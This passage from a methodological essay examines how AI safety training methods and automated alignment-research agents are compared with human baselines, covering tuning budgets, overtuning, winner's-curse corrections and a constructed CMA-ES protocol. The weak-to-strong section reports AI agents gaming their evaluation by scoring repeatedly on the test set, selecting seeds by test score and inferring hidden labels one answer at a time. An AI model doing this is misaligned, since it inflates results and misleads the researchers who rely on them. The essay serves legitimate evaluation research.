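| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% |
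| The same, plus a KL term | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

The KL term trains the model to match a whole distribution of predictions instead of single example answers. The search that reached only 4.5% made more proposals than any other. The best human idea for sycophancy closed 12% without iteration, so it beat both searches limited to supervised fine-tuning.

Each row is a single search, and results vary between searches. When Chen and colleagues repeated searches in a related experiment on sycophancy, the results differed by more than the several-point effect they were trying to measure. The difference between the first two rows is therefore meaningless, but the jump to 18.7% is probably real.

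### Whether the gains carried over

There is good evidence that the agents' methods made the models safer. For every failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. They then used these hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods. They tested the chosen methods with Petri, an auditing tool in which another model generates scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and also applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The gains persisted in nearly all of these tests.

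All of these tests compare the agents' methods against a baseline of no training. Chen and colleagues report no audit or hidden-benchmark results for the human ideas, so the evidence that the agents outperformed the humans comes only from the benchmarks that the agents were optimizing.

It is doubtful that this lead would survive an audit in close cases. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the agents' ranking. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

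| Place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

In the audit, the winner was no safer on deception than a middling method. All of the agents' gains in the upper half of the ranking may have been luck or specific to the benchmarks, although the audit is too noisy to detect small improvements (the deception scores are uncertain by about 0.6 points). A human idea that closed 68% of the gap might do as well in the audit as the winner, which closed 82%.

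A method can even score higher on the benchmark but worse in the audit. In one sycophancy search, the agents could only try ideas that a judge model rated surprising. The best method closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% in the ordinary search at a similar stage. But it did worse in the audit and was barely safer than the untrained model.

The rules for rejecting methods also had a large effect. In a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, and the rules rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests. The best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48.0. A human baseline scored without the same check could look more than twice as good as it should.

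In the study's last comparison, Anthropic's own training did better than an agent. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65% of the gap in an audit covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The comparison probably favors the agent, because it was optimizing for this audit while the full training had many other aims.

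### The weak-to-strong study

An earlier study gave the human side more of a chance to tune. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, looked for ways to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. This stands in for the problem of humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct labels − weak model)

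The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five days (800 agent-hours in total) and reached 0.97.

If the two authors worked eight hours a day, the agents had about seven times as many hours. The agents also started with the code for the human baselines and could invent new methods, while the authors only tuned existing ones. How the search was organized also mattered. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without separate starting directions reached almost three times the human PGR, but their score was still below 0.7.

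The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set became a validation set, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out some of the hidden labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose.

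New tasks are therefore a better test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding, allowing changes only to the hyperparameters. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding; the coding score was about twice that of the best human-tuned baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding.

Luck on the chat task can't easily explain the result on mathematics. But on coding, the lead over the humans shrank from 0.74 to about 0.24. In Anthropic's production training system, one of the agents' top methods improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they didn't extract good enough signals from the larger model, so a better implementation might have worked.

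### An agent that tunes, against baselines that do not

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built *A3*, an agent whose task is closer to ordinary hyperparameter tuning. It starts from one example of bad behaviour, generates similar harmful prompts along with harmless counterparts, and fine-tunes the model on them. Over 30 rounds, it chooses the LoRA settings, the learning rate, the number of epochs and the mix of training data, using the results of all earlier rounds. The goal is a failure rate below 5% with at most a 1% loss on capability benchmarks and as few needless refusals as possible.

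The main baseline trains on a random mix of the same generated data. Zhang and colleagues chose its hyperparameters by hand and kept them fixed, varying only the share of harmful prompts (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%). The baseline therefore had five reported trials, compared with 30 for A3. A3 did better on sycophancy, political neutrality and jailbreaks with Qwen2.5-7B, but its lead mixes the effect of its data choice with that of a longer search over more settings. The evaluation was otherwise careful, because Zhang and colleagues picked the best rounds on validation prompts and reported results on different kinds of prompts.

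Another baseline used sycophancy data from an earlier paper, with the hyperparameters that had worked best for A3's own data. It did badly, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that A3's data is better. The baseline could also have done badly because those hyperparameters didn't suit the earlier paper's data.

The move to Llama-3.1-8B showed how much borrowed settings can hurt. With the settings chosen for Qwen, the random-mix baseline fell from 46% to 12% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The paper left this baseline out of its results and cited the drop as a reason to automate tuning. That is a good reason, but it applies to the baseline as well. Without a retuned baseline, the Llama experiment can't show whether A3's choice of data helps at all. A3's gains on Llama were small, at just over 2 points on sycophancy and 6 on needless refusals.

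A classical algorithm could tune the random mix without an agent. When Ferreira and colleagues gave every tuner the same training time, classical algorithms such as TPE and CMA-ES beat agents that chose settings within fixed ranges. Thirty trials of a classical tuner on the random mix, scored by A3's three criteria, would show how much of A3's lead comes from its data.

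## Tuning every method on the same budget: a worked protocol and its remaining errors

As of December 2026, no published safety study appears to tune every baseline with CMA-ES and then rank the methods. Latif and colleagues use an evolution strategy, but to train a model's weights. Ferreira and colleagues tune hyperparameters with CMA-ES, but for ordinary pretraining, and they compare tuners rather than training methods.

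Unlearning research comes closer. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a separate search of hundreds of trials for every method, using Optuna (which can run CMA-ES but defaults to TPE). In each trial, they ran unlearning and then a fixed amount of retraining on the same material to see how much knowledge came back. On hazardous biology, they rejected any trial that lowered MMLU accuracy by more than one percentage point. They also checked that each search had converged and that its ranges were wide enough.

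Sondej and colleagues report the average of the last 30 or 60 valid trials rather than the best trial. This avoids most of the winner's curse, but it penalizes a method that works well only in a narrow range of settings, because some of those late trials will fall outside that range. Their main baseline, TAR, also ran without its initial noising step, which tuning can't make up for.

### A constructed example

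Nobody has run the following experiment, and its numbers are assumptions. A researcher wants to know whether any of four defences keeps an 8-billion-parameter chat model safer than well-tuned plain fine-tuning does, when the task is school mathematics. All five methods train a LoRA adapter of rank 16 on the same total number of examples, and each has four hyperparameters. Three are common to all: the learning rate (10^−6 to 10^−3), the batch size (8 to 128) and the weight decay (0.01 to 10), all on a logarithmic scale. The fourth differs:

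| Method | Fourth hyperparameter | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Dropout in the adapter | 0 to 0.3 |
| KL penalty on safe prompts | Penalty strength λ | 0.001 to 10, logarithmic |
| Safety examples mixed in | Share of the training data | 0.5% to 50%, logarithmic |
| SafeLoRA | Threshold τ | 0 to 1 |
| Task Arithmetic | Strength α | 0 to 1 |

SafeLoRA with τ = 0 and Task Arithmetic with α = 0 are the same as plain fine-tuning without dropout, and the other two defences come close to it at the bottom of their ranges. A defence that does clearly worse than plain fine-tuning was therefore probably tuned badly.

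Every search starts at the centre of the ranges, with a σ of one fifth of each range. CMA-ES runs eight trials per generation for six generations, or 48 trials per method. If training and scoring together take half an hour on one GPU, the costs are:

| Step | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One search for each of the five methods | 240 | 120 |
| Five fresh seeds for the winner of each search | 25 | 12.5 |
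| Total | 265 | 132.5 |

With eight GPUs, a generation takes half an hour and all five searches take 15 hours. The KL penalty would need somewhat longer per trial because the original model also has to process the safe prompts, so giving every method the same number of trials would give the KL penalty slightly more compute.

### Scoring and selecting the trials

The researcher fixes the scoring rule before the first search. Each trial must meet two requirements. Its mathematics accuracy must be no more than two points below that of plain fine-tuning with default settings, and it must answer at least 90% of the harmless prompts that the original model answers. Trials that meet both rank first, in order of harmful response rate from lowest to highest. The other trials rank below them, starting with those that fall short by the least, and runs that diverge rank last.

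In each trial, the model answers 500 harmful prompts, 500 mathematics problems and 250 harmless prompts from validation sets. The test sets are separate, and their 1,000 harmful prompts come from different sources. Nobody looks at the test results until all five winners are final.

Even with sets of this size, the validation scores are noisy. At an accuracy of 70%, 500 problems give a standard error of about two points, so a model whose true accuracy is two points below the floor would still pass about one time in six. Because the search favors settings that trade accuracy for safety, the winner may well be a model that passed by luck. The researcher should therefore recheck the floors on the test set and report any winner that misses them. Sondej and colleagues reduced a related problem by sampling the MMLU answers at a temperature of 1. When a model always gives its most likely answer,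 a small change in the weights can flip many answers at once, which makes rejection less predictable.

### What to report

The main result is each winner's average test score over the five fresh seeds, reported with the individual scores. If the harmful response rate varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the 95% interval for the difference between two methods is about 3 points either way. The experiment could then confirm a drop from 15% to 5%, but not from 5% to 4%.

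Readers also need the ranges, the scoring rule, the number of trials that met the floors, and the settings and scores of all 240 trials. The best validation score after each generation shows whether a method was still improving when its budget ran out. Five runs of plain fine-tuning at default settings take 2.5 GPU-hours and provide both the accuracy floor and the default baseline for the recovered share. Running the four defences at their published settings would take another 10 GPU-hours.

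A plot of safety against accuracy for all trials lets readers apply a different floor. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method, reports its results this way because the rule for picking one configuration can change the ranking. For each method, it chooses ranges that extend from barely changing the model to reaching the target level of forgetting. It then plots the Pareto frontier, the runs that no other run of the same method beats on both measures. But the frontier consists of the luckiest runs, and a method with more points on the plot tends to get a better frontier. CMA-ES trials are also less suitable for such a plot than a grid, since they cluster around settings that do well under the scoring rule.

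### Ranges that decide the winner

Five fresh seeds protect against a lucky run but not against a badly chosen search range. If the best learning rate for plain fine-tuning lies outside its range, all five runs will understate how well plain fine-tuning can perform.

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, make this argument in general form. They repeated the comparison of Adam with SGD on an image classifier and, like Choi and colleagues, found that SGD's lead disappeared once they also tuned Adam's ε. Both versions of the experiment had narrow confidence intervals, so a significance test would not have exposed the problem.

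To describe it precisely, they imagine a demon who may run as many searches as it likes within a time t, with any ranges and seeds, and may delete results before showing the rest to a reader. Write ◇p if the demon can reliably produce results in which p is true, and Bp if the reader concludes p. A procedure for drawing conclusions is safe from deception if

not (◇Bp and ◇B(not p))

The demon must not be able to make the reader believe either p or not-p at will. A sceptical reader can prevent this by concluding p only if an ordinary reader would conclude p and the demon could not have led that ordinary reader to not-p. If the demon could lead the sceptic to p, then it can't lead the ordinary reader to not-p. The sceptic concludes not-p only if the ordinary reader would, so the demon can't lead the sceptic to not-p either.

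Nobody can check directly what a demon might have done, so Cooper and colleagues also propose a practical test for random search. The researcher runs K × R trials, divides them into R groups of K, and draws a conclusion only if all R groups agree. They prove that this is safe if

R ≥ √(t e^(γK) / K)

where γ limits how much two permitted search distributions may differ (it is the logarithm of the largest ratio between their densities). The requirement grows quickly. Suppose the densities differ by at most a factor of 2, each group has ten trials, and the demon has time for 1,000 trials. Then R is 320, which means 3,200 trials. The guarantee also requires all permitted distributions to cover the same settings, since otherwise the ratio is infinite. It therefore doesn't protect against a range that leaves out the good settings altogether, as the fixed ε did.

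In their own experiment, Cooper and colleagues relaxed the rule. They ran 200 random trials each for SGD, Momentum and Adam, then repeatedly drew 11 results at random and took the majority verdict. In 79% of 10,000 draws, the verdict was that SGD does not beat Adam, and in 83% it was that Momentum does not beat Adam. A reader who requires 75% agreement would accept both conclusions, one who requires 80% only the second, and one who requires 90% neither.

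This test works for random trials because they are interchangeable. CMA-ES trials are not, so the equivalent would be to repeat whole searches. If two equally good methods are compared in five independent pairs of searches, the chance that the same one wins every time is 1 in 16. Running five searches for each of the five methods would take 600 GPU-hours, and any mistake in the search ranges would affect all of them.

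Cooper and colleagues advise widening each range until performance gets worse at the ends, which is their simplest advice and probably the most useful here. For Adam, this moved the range of ε up to between 10^10 and 10^12. In the constructed example, the researcher could check each winning configuration after six generations. If one lies in the outer tenth of a range, that range is too narrow, unless the end is a natural limit such as τ = 0. The researcher would then widen the range and repeat the search, allowing every method the same number of repeats.

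Settings that the researcher doesn't tune can also distort the comparison. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, varied a shared coefficient that rewards random actions. At its base value of 0.005, one method earned a reward of 50.3 and three others earned between 25.3 and 34.0. At 0.02, the first method's reward fell to 29.3 and the others' rose to about 70 to 75. The safety cost stayed nearly the same, at 24 to 26. The constructed example fixes the adapter's rank and the amount of training data, and either could have a similar effect.

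### When more tuning makes the model worse

Even within well-chosen ranges, a search can move from a good setting to a worse one that happened to score better on the validation set. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) measure how often this happens in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*. They call the setting with the best validation score so far the incumbent, and define overtuning as the current incumbent's test error minus the lowest test error of any incumbent up to that point. Relative overtuning divides this by the largest improvement that any incumbent made over the first setting.

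Suppose the default settings give a harmful response rate of 20% on the test prompts, and the later incumbents give 8%, 6% and finally 9%. Overtuning is the 3-point rise from 6% to 9%. The largest improvement over the default was 14 points, so relative overtuning is 3/14, or about 0.21, which means the search lost about a fifth of its largest gain. A value of 1 would mean that the final settings do no better than the default on the test prompts.

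Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs, mostly on tabular data rather than text. They excluded the runs in which tuning hardly improved the test score, about 38.5% of the total. Among the rest, about 60% had no overtuning and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10%, relative overtuning was above 1, meaning the final choice was worse than the first setting tried. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had some in over half of their runs and severe overtuning in more than 15%.

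Longer searches made overtuning more likely, although the effect levelled off. Using more data or averaging over several training and validation splits made it less likely. Bayesian optimization overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by a smaller amount. Schneider and colleagues didn't test CMA-ES.

The detailed part of the study used datasets of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples, so a simple split gave validation sets of 100, 200 or 1,000. The 500 harmful prompts in the constructed example are within that range. Safety fine-tuning adds random variation from the training seed, which may make overtuning worse. When overtuning occurred, it was less severe in searches that used log loss, a graded measure, than in those that used accuracy. This is another reason to tune on a judge's graded harm score instead of a count of harmful answers, if the grades are reliable.

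Some obvious remedies for overtuning work less well than expected. Stopping the search early reduced overtuning only slightly, in a setting where it was already mild. Setting aside extra data for the final choice can backfire because it leaves less data for the search.

A few extra runs would be better used to retrain the leading candidates before choosing a winner. In the constructed example, these could be the three best trials and the final mean m, which depends less on any one lucky trial because it averages over many. Training each of the four with two new seeds and scoring them on the validation prompts takes 4 GPU-hours per method, or 20 in all.

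### Correcting the winner's score

Even if the search picks the right setting, that setting's validation score overstates its performance. In the constructed example, a harmful response rate of 5% measured on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 1 point. If all 48 trials had a true rate of 5%, the lowest measured rate would still be about 2.8%.

Testing the winner on new prompts removes this bias, but some researchers have too few prompts for separate validation and test sets. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, SIREN, for a related case in which a program searches for a good prompt instead of good training settings.

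SIREN starts after the search, with a fixed shortlist of candidates and a pool of questions that the search didn't use. It randomly splits the pool in half, gives each candidate a weight based on its score on one half, and calculates the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other. It repeats this for ten splits and averages the results. To get a confidence interval, it randomly reweights the questions many times and recalculates an approximation of the result each time, without repeating the search.

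Zhang and colleagues tested it with eleven open models on mathematics and law questions, using random search and DSPy, a library that optimizes prompts. The table compares the errors of two ways of reporting a score, averaged over four search budgets. Errors are in percentage points against a common reference.

| Questions and search | Score of the best candidate | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
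| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

The best candidate's score correctly indicated whether the tuned prompt beat the default one in 109 of 176 cases, and SIREN did so in 167.

These results make SIREN look better than it is, because they are measured against the score that SIREN's own weighting rule would achieve. With the settings used, the weights are almost equal. A candidate with 40% accuracy gets a weight of 52.5%, and one with 30% accuracy gets 47.5%. SIREN would report about 35%, although a developer who used the better candidate would get about 40%. Much of the apparent bias in the first column is therefore the difference between the best candidate and an average one. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh questions, the average error was 0.22 points for the best candidate's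 score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both got the right direction in 165 of 176 cases.

The simpler version, which picks the single best candidate on one half and scores it on the other, answers the question most developers have, but it does poorly when candidates are nearly tied. In a simulation, its confidence intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for the smooth weights.

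For safety training, either version would correct for luck in the prompts but not in the training seed, because both treat the trained models as fixed. The constructed example doesn't need SIREN because it has a separate test set and five fresh seeds. SIREN could help a researcher who has only 200 harmful prompts of the relevant kind.

### Methods with more hyperparameters

Real methods have different numbers of hyperparameters, a difficulty the constructed example avoids by giving every method four. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), the grid for plain fine-tuning has three learning rates and four training lengths, which makes 12 combinations. The grid for Bad Teacher, another unlearning method, adds three temperatures, which makes 36.

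Tripling the trials keeps the grid equally dense, but it also gives Bad Teacher more chances to score well by luck. If all settings were equally good and the scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 36 would on average be about half a standard deviation better than the best of 12. New seeds and test data remove this advantage from the final score, but they can't make up for the poorer coverage of Bad Teacher's larger search space that equal trials would give.

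Which error is worse depends on the claim. If a paper claims that a new method with more hyperparameters beats its baseline, equal trials are the stricter test. A win is convincing, but a loss may only mean the budget was too small. A developer who wants to know which method is better after thorough tuning should instead let both searches run until they stop improving. A budget of, say, 12 trials per hyperparameter is a reasonable compromise, although CMA-ES needs slightly more than that for the larger search.

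de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues (2021), in *Tuning as a Means of Assessing the Benefits of New Ideas*, deal with the case in which the new method is an old one plus a component. Their procedure is to tune the old system, add the new component and its settings to the search space, tune again in exactly the same way, and compare both the scores and the chosen settings. By chance, the system they tuned was CMA-ES itself, in a version with interchangeable parts. The tuner was irace, which tests many configurations side by side and drops those that are clearly losing.

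They added new rules for adapting the step size and, separately, new ways of handling points outside the search range. They ran irace four times on each of 24 test functions, with 1,000 runs of CMA-ES per search, and then ran each finalist 25 more times. Results were mixed, with a slightly negative trend. On one function, a new step-size rule improved the score by 17.1%. On another, the best configuration from the larger search space scored 1,480, which was worse than the 1,159 from the smaller one (lower is better).

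The larger space contained everything in the smaller one, so the search must have done worse either because it had more to cover or because of chance. The two configurations had differed by only 7% during tuning. The winner's curse appeared again, as the finalists' median performance in the fresh runs was 3.4% worse than irace had predicted.

On the function with the 17.1% improvement, the best configurations with the new step-size rules also used different weights for averaging the candidates. Adding a new rule to the default configuration would not have tested this combination. Similarly, a safety penalty could need a higher learning rate than plain fine-tuning does.

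To test a safety penalty, the researcher would first tune plain fine-tuning, then search again with the penalty strength as an additional hyperparameter. Starting the second search from the best plain settings makes the penalized method unlikely to do much worse than plain fine-tuning. But the penalized method then benefits from 96 trials across the two searches, so plain fine-tuning should also get a second search from those settings.

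### Cost and cheaper versions

Cost is the most serious practical objection to equal-budget tuning. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the constructed example costs about $400, which most research groups can afford, but it covers only one model and one dataset. Four models and five datasets would take 2,650 GPU-hours and cost about $8,000. *SafeTuneBed* took its settings from earlier papers and needed about 200 GPU-hours for all its experiments.

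Some papers already run enough tuning trials to tune two methods separately, but use them all in a single search. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tried 108 combinations of learning rate, epochs and batch size for fine-tuning on 1,200 examples, and scored each on unsafe answers and needless refusals. It then used the best combination to compare its data selection method with others. Those 108 runs would be enough for two separate 48-trial searches, one for the new selection method and one for the strongest competing method.

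The table shows what some variations on the constructed example would cost:

| Version | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Only plain fine-tuning and the most promising defence | 53 |
| Search on a 1-billion-parameter model, then five learning rates on the large one | 40 |
| All five methods, one search each | 132.5 |
| All five methods, three searches each | 397.5 |

Comparing only two methods loses the least, because it still shows whether the leading defence beats a well-tuned baseline, and the researcher can add other defences later under the same rules.

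The small-model version follows the two-stage approach of Yüce and colleagues and assumes that a trial takes an eighth of the time it would on the large model. Its weakness is that the best settings can shift with model size, by different amounts for different methods. Retuning only the learning rate on the large model doesn't help if the penalty strength also has to change, as it did for some of the defences against emergent misalignment.

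Shorter training runs are riskier because the settings that work best in them may not suit full-length runs. When Yüce and colleagues used one-epoch trials to save time on RWKU, they kept the learning rate fixed because such short runs gave an unreliable signal about it. Safety can also change late in training, as it did in adversarial training.

Cutting the scoring short is safer than cutting the training short. If a trial's model answers half of the first 100 harmful prompts, that trial is almost certainly not the best, and CMA-ES needs only its approximate rank. Stopping the scoring early saves little time if training takes most of the half hour, but it saves a lot of money if a paid judge model scores every answer.

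Researchers can also screen many methods with small trials and tune only the promising ones. *ReSI* (2026), a system for repeated rounds of safety training, does this with default hyperparameters and equal numbers of training examples. It also gives some candidates a second chance if their first gains were modest but much more training data is available. Screening this way can eliminate a method with poor defaults before anyone tunes it, as would have happened to Task Arithmetic at full strength in SafeTune's medical case study. Running three trials per method at different strengths would be safer than running one.

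The choice of tuner hardly affects how much compute tuning takes. Random search suits a paper whose main claim is that a method is easy to tune, because it gives readers a complete tuning curve. TPE or CMA-ES is better for a paper that claims the best attainable safety.
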